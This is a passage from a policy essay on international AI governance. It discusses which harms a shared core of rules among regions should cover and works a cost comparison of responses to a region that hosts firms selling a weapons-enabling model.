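Political speech is a hard case, but it should stay out of the core, mainly because the regions disagree about what the harm is. The test only works when all sides recognise the same outcome as a disaster. China regards some criticism of its government as dangerous, and a common rule might oblige other countries to suppress it. Foreign propaganda still crosses borders, and a free country cannot block all of it without ceasing to be free. A country can sometimes reverse the damage. In December 2024, Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after evidence of a covert online campaign,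 and the country voted again in May 2025. Slow damage to trust is harder to notice and repair.

Regions can mostly decide their own labour protections because governments can retrain workers, support their incomes and tax imported services. But in an IMF paper, *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues (2026) warn that automation could shrink revenue from taxes on wages just as social spending rises, and they recommend coordination on taxation. AI companies may move their profits out of a country that taxes them heavily. This is a reason for willing countries to agree on taxes, but countries that stay out would do no irreversible harm.

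The test misses two kinds of harm. The first is slow erosion through competition, which *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, an essay on the long-term future of AI, warns against alongside domination by one actor. Each region might hand slightly more of its army or economy to AI because its rivals had done so, and no single event would meet the three conditions. The second is harm that a government does to its own people. A state that used AI to hunt down a minority would commit an outrage even if it did no damage abroad. The core only lists what rivals need to agree on to be safe from each other, and governments can still pursue human rights through treaties, sanctions and asylum.

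### A fifth region that hosts what the others forbid

Suppose regions A, B, C and D adopt the core, and region E lets companies sell a model that helps customers make contagious weapons. E earns 3 a year from hosting these companies. The model adds a 0.4% chance each year of an epidemic that would cost the other four regions 10,000, so their expected loss is 40 a year.

The four regions could tolerate E. They could spend 10 a year on defences that halve the risk. They could exclude E from their markets and chip supplies, at a cost of 15 a year in lost trade for as long as E holds out. Or they could pay E 5 a year to close the companies down. Assume E has a 50% chance of giving in to exclusion at once and an 80% chance of honouring a paid agreement.

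| Response | Expected yearly cost of the response | Remaining expected loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Toleration** | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| **Border defences** | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| **Exclusion** | 7.5 | 20 | 27.5 |
| **Payment** | 5 | 8 | 13 |

With these numbers, payment is the cheapest option, and it remains so unless the chance that E keeps its word falls below about 44%. ICT4Peace (2026), a Swiss foundation, notes that the nuclear non-proliferation regime also paired its restrictions with a promise to share peaceful technology. But other regions might copy E. If three more threatened to become havens and received 5 each, the total cost would rise to 28, slightly more than the cost of exclusion. The four could discourage this by offering the same benefits, such as compute and access to models, to every region that joins the core, so that no region gains by threatening to become a haven first.

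Paying a region to comply also requires inspections. In 1994 the United States promised North Korea two nuclear power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil in return for freezing its plutonium programme. Inspectors confirmed the freeze, but the agreement collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. E could likewise close its best-known companies and let others continue under new names.

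Exclusion can work if E needs what the others sell, as the ozone treaty's trade measures showed. It would fail if one of the four secretly bought E's services or protected it as an ally. North Korea has survived decades of sanctions largely because China still trades with it. A region that has already lost its trade has less reason to answer a warning call. Exclusion also doesn't stop people from using models they have already downloaded.

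Border defences protect against more than E, though they look expensive in the table. DNA synthesis companies can screen orders, and laboratories can test sewage for unfamiliar viruses. These measures would also help against a stolen model or a criminal at home, and their cost doesn't rise with the number of havens. Blocking E's websites would be much less useful, because determined customers could get around the block.

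The four regions should therefore build defences whatever E does, offer it the same benefits as any other member, and deny it chips and AI services if it refuses. They should tolerate anything outside the core, even if E's privacy law is careless or its chatbots insult foreign presidents. They will be tempted to call a competitor's cheap product a danger to humanity so that they can exclude it. To resist this, they could require evidence for all three conditions before adding a rule, and let each rule expire unless they renew it.

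None of this would work if E were the United States or China. Excluding either country would harm the others too much, and they could not pay it enough to give up something it badly wanted, so the core can contain only what both accept.
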